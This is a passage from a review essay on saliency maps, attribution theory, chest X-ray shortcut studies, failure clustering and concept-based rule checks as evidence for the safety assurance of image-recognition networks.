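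The comparison on untagged images is too pessimistic in one respect, because an assessor who looks through maps of ordinary images may come across the tag by chance. If one image in a hundred carries the tag, a random sample of about 300 maps has a 95% chance of including at least one from a tagged image. The assessor would still have to notice the tag and rule out a false alarm.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations from faulty and sound networks. Researchers can train both kinds, but an assessor usually receives one network without knowing whether it is faulty.

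### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what anyone can infer from an attribution alone. The earlier one-feature example shows the difficulty. Compare three functions at x = 2, with a baseline of 0:

- f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which is flat at x = 2
- g(x) = x/2, which is rising
- h(x) = min(2x, 3 − x), which is falling

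All three functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so any complete method must give x an attribution of 1 in each case. A reader cannot tell from that attribution whether increasing x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The theorem extends this to networks with many features, for methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

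Fix an input x, a feature j and a distance δ. The user wants to know which of two behaviours the network shows as feature j varies between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ, for example rising or falling. The user applies some decision rule to the attribution. Let Spec be the rule's chance of a correct answer for the least favourable network with the first behaviour, and Sens its chance for the least favourable network with the second. Then, for every complete and linear method and every rule:

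Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

The proof requires two assumptions. The first is that feature j can vary continuously around xⱼ and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. The second is that the family of possible networks is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Networks with rectifiers need only moderate size to meet this condition. The proof uses this flexibility to construct a network with any combination of local behaviour and attribution value.

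The theorem therefore shows that two common inferences do not always hold: that increasing a feature with a positive attribution will raise the output, and that a feature with zero attribution has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues mention researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero as proof that some entry criteria had no effect on the survival results. That conclusion may be true, but the Shapley values alone can't establish it.

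The result concerns the worst case, so attributions might still work well on the networks people actually train. To check this, the team trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions showed which way a feature pushed the output and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, whereas inspectors normally look at whole regions, so those results may understate how useful the maps are.

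Several possibilities remain. The theorem does not apply to linear models, or where the user knows enough about the network to exclude the awkward cases. It does not cover the plain gradient, which answers questions about sufficiently small changes perfectly. And the user can query the network directly. Suppose that the output never changes by more than L times the change in a feature. To find out whether a change of up to δ in one feature can alter the output by at least ε, the user tries n random values in that range. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability of at least:

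1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For the ten pixels of a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries, which an assessor could run before release but not while a car is moving. The guarantee also depends on knowing L.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features together. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so these results are a reason to prefer scoring regions over single pixels.

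### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the randomisation tests to vet new methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them from classifiers to object detectors. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a new image classifier layer by layer, finds that its saliency maps change a great deal, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test does not justify this conclusion, because Binder and colleagues showed that noisy maps also change a great deal.

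*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of attribution methods with a checklist for reporting them, reviews proofs that Integrated Gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties, including three proofs from 2025. According to the paper, the 2025 proofs strengthen the case for Integrated Gradients, but each proof fixes the type of method and the path from the baseline in advance. Proving uniqueness does not rebut Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because completeness is both one of the desirable properties and a condition of the theorem.

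*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, describes another problem, which appears when a developer retrains a model. If two features rise and fall together, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. To be faithful to each model, a ranking of features by importance then has to change from one to the other, so it can't also be stable. A computer proof checker has verified the core proof, but an assessor would still have to find out whether the network in question has such features. If it does, a ranking made for one version is poor evidence about the next, even if both score the same on the test set.

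None of these three papers overturns the findings about unsuspected faults. To test directly whether saliency maps reveal such faults, researchers would need to give inspectors a mixture of faulty and sound networks without telling them what to look for, then count how many of each kind the inspectors reject. The 2022 experiment with 200 participants came close to this design, but an assessor can't work out a detection rate from its median ratings.

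## Chest X-ray classifiers that learned the wrong cue

Researchers planted the faults in those experiments, but chest X-ray classifiers have developed similar faults by accident. External tests, explanation methods and edited images each helped find these faults in a different way.

### A pneumonia classifier that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) in Maryland, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested each network on new patients from these two hospitals and on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. They mainly measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing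 gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The 0.931 overstates how much pooling the data improved the network. Within each hospital, the pooled network did about as well as the network trained there alone. Its advantage came from ranking X-rays from one hospital above X-rays from the other.

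The hospital alone predicts the pneumonia label well because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried that label, against 1.2% at the NIH. As a result, about 92% of the X-rays labeled pneumonia in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUC equal to the average of those two shares, about 0.86, which matches the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

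Much of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana comes from the inflated pooled figure rather than from the move to a new hospital, since the same network achieved close to 0.815 within Mount Sinai. The pooled network also had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, although the 95% interval is wide (0.745 to 0.885) because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. An assessor who saw only the Indiana column would have had no reason to suspect that the network used the hospital as a cue.

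The inflated figure still matters in practice. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the pooled network wrongly flagged 29% of the pneumonia-free X-rays in the pooled test and 77% of those in Indiana.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the team drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% in every set. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test data and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on pooled data and 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 on pooled data and 0.683 in Indiana. The rise on pooled data is clear, but the decline in Indiana is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, and the team obtained it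 without any explanation method.

Zech and colleagues used heat maps on a different network, which they had trained to identify the hospital. This network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The maps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. They also showed that, on average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so painting over the token would leave plenty of other clues. The maps show which cues were available. The evidence that the pneumonia networks exploited the difference between hospitals comes from the experiment with pneumonia rates.

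Training and using a network at a single hospital does not avoid the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images from portable scanners came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The team later learned that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. They noticed these differences only when they looked through the images by hand.

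The study can't fully explain why the hospitals differed. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, but its labelling software also counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so part of the cue may have come from the labelling.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, many developers collected COVID-19 X-rays from one source and X-rays without COVID-19 from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks trained on such data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021).

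The team could not download the published classifiers. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that researchers released instructions for building their models instead of the trained models. The team followed these instructions, with variations, to build hundreds of networks. The results are therefore evidence about a common way of building classifiers, and an assessor of a particular product would still have to test that product.

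DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset combined 408 images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 NIH X-rays taken before COVID-19. The second came from the Valencia region of Spain and seemed less likely to contain shortcuts, because both its parts came from one region and one research team. Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 when tested on that dataset and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images scored 0.995 on that dataset and 0.70 on the first. Since guessing gives 0.5, the networks trained on the first dataset lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing when tested on the other dataset, and those trained on the Spanish images lost 60%.

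The outside tests showed that performance fell and by how much, but not which cues the networks were using. The team also considered explanations for the drop that did not involve a wrong cue. For example, published images might show more obvious disease, while a Spanish patient could test positive with clear lungs. A large gap remained, with AUCs of 0.973 and 0.74, when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and simpler networks did no better.

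To look for the cause, DeGrave and colleagues drew saliency maps with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baseline images instead of one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, image edges and the position of the shoulders, none of which is a sign of COVID-19.

A second method trained a pair of generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and positive X-rays into negative ones. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also changed markers and image borders. These changes show how the two collections differ, but a classifier may not use all of those differences. The team therefore ran the classifiers on the altered images, and the classifiers usually changed their answers.

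The most direct evidence came from editing single features. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for one negative X-ray was about one in a million. It rose to about one half after the team pasted in the marker from a positive X-ray. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised the output by more. Pasting the negative X-ray's marker into the positive one cut the odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280, although the network still classified the image as positive. The test used only one pair of images, so it shows that a marker can have a large effect but not how often it does.

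From the saliency maps, the team got a list of cues the classifier might be using, which outside testing could not provide. Unlike the inspectors who missed planted faults, they already had reason to be suspicious, because the AUC had fallen so far. They then confirmed the suspected cues by editing images, a test that didn't depend on the maps being faithful.

DeGrave and colleagues also argue that outside tests alone may miss shortcuts, because the same shortcut can exist at several hospitals. One example is the direction of the X-ray beam through the patient. In the Spanish collection, the beam went from front to back in 58% of the COVID-19 images and about 5% of the others. Sorting by direction alone would give an AUC of about 0.77, by the same calculation as for the two hospitals. If another hospital also used front-to-back images mainly for its sickest patients, a network that had learned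 only the direction could pass the outside test.

An assessor can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each designed to respond to one possible shortcut. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the rest, the shortcut is present in the dataset. The method found shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. It can rule out only the shortcuts that its networks are designed to detect.

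These faults helped keep the classifiers out of hospitals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models for reading scans, and the paper names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Saliency maps compared with radiologists' markings

A hospital might try to check a classifier by seeing whether its saliency maps highlight the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) tested this approach with seven saliency methods and ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, on 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and three others marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. The researchers measured how much each map overlapped the outline and whether its brightest point fell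 inside.

Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods located the findings significantly less accurately than the radiologists in the benchmark group. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, which a clinician might particularly want help with. Maps tended to be more accurate when the network was more confident.

A map that misses the disease may be unfaithful to the network, or it may correctly show that the network is using something else. DeGrave and colleagues make this point about an earlier comparison of the same kind. To test their own maps, they hid the 10% of pixels that the maps ranked highest in each of 100 X-rays. This shifted the network's output significantly more than hiding random pixels did, although their text and figure caption disagree about the direction of the shift. Without a check like this,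 an assessor can't accept or reject the network based on how well the map overlaps the disease.

### Clinicians working with a biased model

Even a faithful map helps in patient care only if clinicians act on it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a randomised online experiment with 457 US hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

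The clinicians first assessed two patients without help. They then assessed six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. For example, the biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, and the biased model's heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis.

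| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have lowered accuracy slightly or recovered more than half of the loss, but explanations like these are unlikely to fully protect clinicians from a biased model. Most of the clinicians, who worked through written cases online, had not known before the study that such models could be systematically biased, so training might improve the result.

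### Validation, interpretable models or a safety case

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that clinicians can't tell from explanations of single cases whether to trust an output. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing what the network detected there, and clinicians tend to assume it was the right thing. Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on thorough validation instead, though they still consider explanations useful for debugging and audits.

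The clinician experiment supports Ghassemi's team about single cases, and so does the pneumonia study, which relied mainly on tests and controlled changes to the data. The COVID-19 study complicates the case for validation, because a model that uses a shortcut shared by several hospitals would pass a test at another of those hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their own work is closer to the audits that Ghassemi's team accepts, because specialists used the maps to choose what to test and did not ask doctors to judge patients from them.

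In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin (2019) objects to using opaque models for such decisions. She argues that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also doubts that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially when each feature in the data has a clear meaning. For images, she points to interpretable networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples.

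The rule that ranks X-rays by hospital is a useful test of Rudin's argument. It is completely interpretable and scored 0.861, so being interpretable did not make it safe. But anyone who read the rule would reject it immediately, whereas researchers needed five specially constructed datasets to show that networks were using the same cue. Neither X-ray study tried an image model of the kind Rudin recommends, so they don't show how much accuracy a classifier would lose by using one.

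*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) gives some evidence of how much predictive performance is lost by using simpler models. The study, by safety engineers at the University of York and a hospital doctor, compared models that use 25 items in an intensive-care record to predict whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. A convolutional network had an AUC of 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree.

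This counts against Rudin's view for that dataset, where features such as heart rate do have clear meanings. But a simpler neural network scored only 0.784, so being opaque didn't by itself make a model accurate. The team also left out generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, though they list them as interpretable. A better interpretable model might have closed some of the gap.

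Jia and colleagues agree with Rudin that an interpretable model is preferable when it performs about as well as an opaque one. When it performs worse, they would accept the opaque model and use explanations as one part of a safety case. They also agree with Ghassemi's team that explanations describe what a model does but don't establish whether it should do it, and they leave that judgement to clinicians.

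### Where an explanation enters the safety case

The York safety case for the ventilator model starts from the claim that the model meets its safety requirement, which is to predict readiness in time. The team divides this into claims about the data, the choice of algorithm, the training, and verification and validation. Explanations support claims at three points:

- **Training.** The team was unsure whether to include patients who had to go back on a ventilator within 48 hours. For one patient whom the network had wrongly judged ready, they estimated how each training example had affected the error. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients of this kind, and the team left the whole group out.
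- **Robustness.** For one patient, they looked for the smallest changes to the record that would reverse the prediction. At least five items had to change, which suggests that the prediction did not hang on one measurement.
- **Clinical association.** They averaged importance scores over the whole dataset and compared the ranking with medical evidence. The level of sedation and the amount of oxygen supplied came top, as clinicians would expect, while ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero.

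The three pieces of evidence vary in strength. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient can't establish robustness. They give reasons for their choice of importance method but report no test of its faithfulness on this network. Readers may also infer from the low scores for ethnicity and gender that a feature with an attribution near zero has no effect, an inference Bilodeau and colleagues warned about. If the scores were averaged with their signs, a feature that raised the prediction for some patients and lowered it for others could also end up near zero. Changing the recorded ethnicity and counting how many predictions change would be a more direct check. The York team says that the model would often need clinical trials before use, whatever its explanations showed.

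*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* assigns explanations to documents that England's health service already requires:

| Stage | Document | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | Hazard log | Importance rankings across the dataset, checks for bias |
| Verification and validation | Clinical risk management file | Explanations of single cases, tests with altered inputs |
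| Clinical evaluation | Clinical evaluation report | Heat maps for clinicians, review of their usability |
| Controlling risk | Clinical safety case | Summary of findings, linked to the remaining risks |
| After release | Surveillance plan and reports | Checks for changes in explanations over time |

The X-ray studies suggest that explanations suit the hazard log but need more caution in the clinical evaluation. A hazard log entry such as "the network may be using the left-right marker" only needs to be plausible enough to test, and the test, swapping the marker, would then belong in the risk management file. In the clinical evaluation, clinicians may find a heat map clear and easy to use and still follow a biased model, so a usability review should also measure whether the map helps them reject wrong predictions.

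### What regulators and the NHS ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency have jointly published several sets of guiding principles for medical devices that use machine learning. *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021) recommends representative data, tests under clinically relevant conditions, clear information for users and monitoring after release. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) recommends that manufacturers communicate a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. Both are guidance, and neither prescribes an explanation method or requires an explanation of every output.

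Jia and colleagues draw three objectives from an FDA proposal and international guidance on medical software: adequate performance, correctly built software, and outputs that are clinically meaningful for the intended use. They see a role for explanations only in the third. A manufacturer could support that objective with clinical evidence alone.

The NHS safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it, require a hazard log, a clinical safety case and monitoring in use. According to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, they do not define what evidence of interpretability an AI system should provide. A safety officer can therefore ask for saliency maps or marker swaps, but has no standard for how many are enough.

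The 2021 principles are more specific about the fault that Zech and colleagues found. Under these principles, developers should keep training and test data independent and consider every source of dependence, including shared patients, data acquisition methods and sites. A pooled test set drawn from the training hospitals, like the one that gave 0.931, would therefore need close scrutiny even if it contained only new patients.

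## Failure clustering and concept checks for safety analysis

The X-ray researchers found suspicious cues one at a time, and each could become an entry in a hazard log. But a safety engineer needs a list of all the conditions in which a network tends to fail, and a single test can produce thousands of wrong answers to review. Some researchers sort these failures into groups that an engineer can name. Others start from a requirement in ordinary words, such as "a head belongs to a person", and check whether the network's outputs satisfy it.

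### Sorting failures into groups

IEE, a Luxembourg sensor maker, is developing networks that tell where a driver is looking or whether the driver's eyes are open. Working with IEE, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, present HUDD, a method that groups a network's failures by likely cause:

1. Run the network on a labelled test set and keep the images it gets wrong.
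2. Compute a heatmap of each internal layer for each of these images. The heatmap method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output score and shares it out backwards. If unit i has activation aᵢ and a positive weight wᵢₗ to unit l in the next layer, it receives the share aᵢwᵢₗ / Σₖ aₖwₖₗ of unit l's relevance.
3. For each layer, rescale the heatmaps to a common range and measure the distance between every pair of images, which is the square root of the summed squared differences.
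4. Treat every image as its own cluster, then keep merging the two clusters whose union adds the least variance. Choose the number of clusters beyond which further splitting hardly makes them tighter.
5. Keep the layer with the tightest clusters.
6. Have an engineer look at a few images from each cluster and name the condition they share.

For the gaze detector, two clusters showed eyes with the pupil barely visible. Two others showed eyes whose gaze was close to the boundary between two of the eight directions the network can report. Another showed eyes looking straight ahead, for which the designers had provided no output. More training images would not fix that fault, because the network needs a ninth output. For a network that judges head position, two clusters showed faces with visible white teeth, which were absent from the training images.

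SAFE, a later version from the same group, doesn't need the network's internals (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022, *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*). It passes the failing images through VGG-16, a standard network already trained on ImageNet, and describes each image by 512 of VGG-16's internal values. It then compresses these to 256 values and looks for dense regions. An image with enough neighbours within a set distance forms the core of a cluster, and images close to a core join it. SAFE discards the rest as noise.

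SAFE generally matched or beat HUDD, so white-box access added little here. An outside assessor could run SAFE with only the failing images. But SAFE groups those images by features from VGG-16, which may differ from the features the network under assessment used. SAFE also discards images outside dense regions as noise, which is risky in safety work. For the head-position network, a dense region needed at least nine images, so a condition that caused three failures would probably have been missing from the results.

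### How well the groups match causes

The two teams tested their methods on the same six kinds of network. Four came from IEE's work and used simulated images. The other two used real photographs, one to recognise traffic signs and one to tell whether a person wears glasses. With HUDD, an engineer who looks at five images per cluster inspects between 1.5% and 23% of the failures.

Five images seem to be enough for people to identify the condition they share. Attaoui and colleagues asked 19 doctoral students to pick the shared condition from a list of descriptions. With five images, 89% of the answers were right, compared with 74% with fifteen. The sample is too small to establish that more images made the task harder. The students also chose from a list, whereas an engineer at work has to think of the condition.

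To check the clusters, both teams used the simulator's settings, such as the angle of the head. They counted a cluster as explanatory if at least one setting varied at most half as much within the cluster as across all failures, and if that setting's average was close to a value the researchers had marked in advance as likely to cause errors. By this measure, 86% of SAFE's clusters were explanatory for the gaze detector, 100% for the open-eye detector and 90% for the head-position network. HUDD's figures were 86%, 57% and 88%.

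The second condition is lenient. The gaze detector's eight boundaries are 45° apart, and an average within about 11° of one counts as close, so half of all possible angles qualify.

Both measures also leave out the images that the network got right. A partly hidden eye in half of the failures is little evidence of a cause if half of the correct answers show one too. An engineer with a simulator can test this by generating, say, 1,000 images with a partly hidden eye and counting the failures. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair*, Fahmy (2023) runs a similar test with a tool called SEDE, which describes each cluster as a set of ranges for the simulator's settings. Fahmy then compares the network's accuracy inside those ranges with its accuracy overall.

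An assessor would also ask what the clusters missed. SAFE's clusters typically covered 92% of the marked values for the gaze detector, 64% for the open-eye detector and 80% for the head-position network, although Attaoui and colleagues conclude that the clusters capture all possible causes of error in the networks studied. The gaps in the open-eye results concern the direction of gaze, which matters little to whether an eye is open. The gaps for head position are more worrying because neither method produced a cluster for faces bowed far down, a position a drowsy driver might well be in, though a looser threshold would have revealed it.

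There were no simulator settings to compare with for the two networks that used real photographs, so the evidence for them is the number of clusters and the results of retraining.

### Retraining as a measure of success

Both tools also help improve the network. The engineer collects new images, and the tool selects those closest to the existing clusters. The engineer labels the selected images and retrains the network on them and the old images. The teams compared the results with two baselines. One adds randomly chosen images, and the other adds only randomly chosen images that the network gets wrong. The table gives accuracy on the test set.

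| Network | Before | Better baseline | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head position | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Glasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

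Most of the large gains come from adding new images, however they are chosen. Choosing them with HUDD adds 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points over the better baseline, and choosing them with SAFE adds 0.5 to 5.3.

These gains provide little evidence about the safety analysis because, as Fahmy and colleagues point out, retraining doesn't use the engineer's inspection of the clusters. A tool could therefore raise accuracy with clusters that nobody can name, or give an engineer a clear list of hazards without raising accuracy. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) makes the general point that an evaluation has to measure the safety concern it is meant to address. For a list of hazards, that would mean counting the real hazards the engineer found and those missing from the list.

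In *SAFE*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) describe how engineers are supposed to use the clusters. The engineer estimates how likely each condition is and whether a failure could cause harm, then decides whether the system is fit for production. If it isn't, the engineer can retrain the network or add a second camera so that both eyes are always visible. A second camera could remove the hazard without changing the original network's accuracy.

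Retraining can arguably count as safety evidence too. *HUDD* (2022) argues that the tool it describes lets engineers show that they took measures to improve safety, which regulations expect. That is reasonable if the record shows which condition failed, what the engineers changed and how often the condition fails now. An overall accuracy figure doesn't include this information.

The published figures have a further weakness as safety evidence. The tools don't add test images to the training data, but they choose new training images that resemble failures in the test set, and the teams then measure the improvement on that same test set. An assessor should ask for results on a fresh test set, and for a new round of clustering, because the old clusters describe the network before retraining.

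### From a requirement to a check

Failure clustering can only find conditions that have already caused errors in a test. In *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, her thesis, Schwalbe (2022) starts instead from what people already know about the world. She observes that many safety requirements relate everyday concepts, as in "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". A typical pedestrian detector outputs boxes with labels such as "person" but has no output for "eye" or "head", so an engineer can't test this requirement on its outputs alone.

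Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, avoid this problem by attaching a small classifier, called a concept model, to one of the detector's internal layers. At each position in the image, the concept model takes a weighted sum of the layer's feature maps and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. People mark the heads in a set of images, and training adjusts the concept model's weights, leaving the detector unchanged, until high numbers coincide with the marks.

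The engineer then writes the requirement as a rule. For the requirement that heads and limbs belong to a person, the rule at position p is:

IsBodyPart(p) → there is a position q close to p where IsPerson(q)

The concept models supply the left side of the rule, and the detector's bounding boxes supply the right. Schwalbe and colleagues chose this rule because a violation may show that the detector fails when only a few body parts are visible. SMIRK also had difficulty with partly hidden pedestrians.

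Both sides of the rule are degrees of confidence, so the team uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In one version, if the left side has the value a and the right side b, the truth of the rule is min(1, 1 − a + b). If the concept model is 0.9 confident of a head and the detector is only 0.2 confident of a person nearby, the truth of the rule is 0.3. If the confidences are 0.55 and 0.45, it is 0.9, because the two sides nearly agree. Ordinary logic with a cut-off at 0.5 would treat both cases as complete breaches. The truth values are meaningful only if the confidences are well calibrated, meaning that statements made with 0.9 confidence are right about nine times in ten.

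An engineer can use the resulting scores in three ways:

- **Finding difficult cases.** The images with the lowest scores go to a person for inspection.
- **Comparing networks.** The average score over a test set shows which of two detectors respects the rule better.
- **Monitoring in use.** A run-time monitor raises an alarm wherever the truth of the rule falls too low.

Once the concept models exist, the check needs no further labels, so an engineer could run it on ordinary road footage. It takes only one pass through the network and a few extra operations, so it is far more practical in a moving car than methods that rerun the network many times. Schwalbe and colleagues tested it on two modern object detectors and report that they found a substantial proportion of the detection errors with a single rule.

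One related check in the thesis tests whether the network represents relevant concepts at all, and another tests whether its representation of a person stays the same when the person's size changes. A third approximates the network's reasoning with a simpler set of logical rules that people can read.

### What the rule check can miss

The most serious limit is that if the concept model finds no head, a is 0 in the formula and the rule is completely true, whatever the detector reports. The concept model reads the detector's internal activity, so if a man in a dark coat has left no trace there, both will miss him and the image will get a perfect score. The check catches a missed pedestrian only when the network has picked up part of the person but failed to report one. An assessor would need to know what share of misses are of this kind and how many false alarms the monitor raises.

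The check also depends on labelled concepts, so a rule about wheelchairs cannot be checked until someone has labelled wheelchairs. Concept models need relatively few labels, but Schwalbe still had to create them for two of her datasets.

The concept model may fail to find a concept even with good labels. This may be because the network does not separate legs from other objects, such as lamp posts, in its internal activity. But the engineer may also have picked the wrong layer, or the concept may need a more complex model than a weighted sum. A failed concept model is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. A successful one shows that the layer contains the information, but the network might still not use it to detect people.

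Concept models can make mistakes of their own. Their output is coarser than the image, so a detected arm may extend past the edge of the person and cause a false breach. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) examines another possible error, where the background influences the concept model. A head detector that partly relied on pavements would be least reliable for people in unusual places.

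Even a perfect score on the rule check would cover only part of a safety assessment. In her chapter of the survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), Schwalbe distinguishes verification from validation, which establishes whether the stated requirements are enough to make a system safe. The rule check is a form of verification. It also covers only the images it is run on, so it is a test and not a formal proof.

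### Acceptance and later work

Attaoui and colleagues report that safety engineers, machine-learning researchers and chief technology officers at IEE confirmed over several meetings that SAFE's results were useful. These are the tool's intended users, so their approval counts in its favour, but IEE also helped to fund the research and was developing some of the networks. Attaoui and colleagues name no outside assessor or certification body that accepted the clusters as evidence. Schwalbe's thesis includes a template for a safety argument and shows where concept checks would fit. Schwalbe adds that gaps in the evidence must be filled before such an argument would be convincing.

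Traceable failure analysis is still needed. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), a study of driving systems, lists it among its safety goals.

Some recent work combines the two approaches. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) looks for weak spots along the dimensions of the operational design domain, so every weak spot already has a name. For SMIRK, clothing might have been such a dimension, and the construction worker would have stood out. The method can't find a weakness along a dimension that nobody listed. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses vision-language models, which handle both images and text.

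*Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) proposes making networks more robust by searching for inputs that break a concept-based rule, rather than inputs that merely change the output. A later paper with the same main title, *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026), applies the idea to removing shortcuts. Such a search could give an assessor concrete counterexamples, but failing to find any would not prove that none exist.

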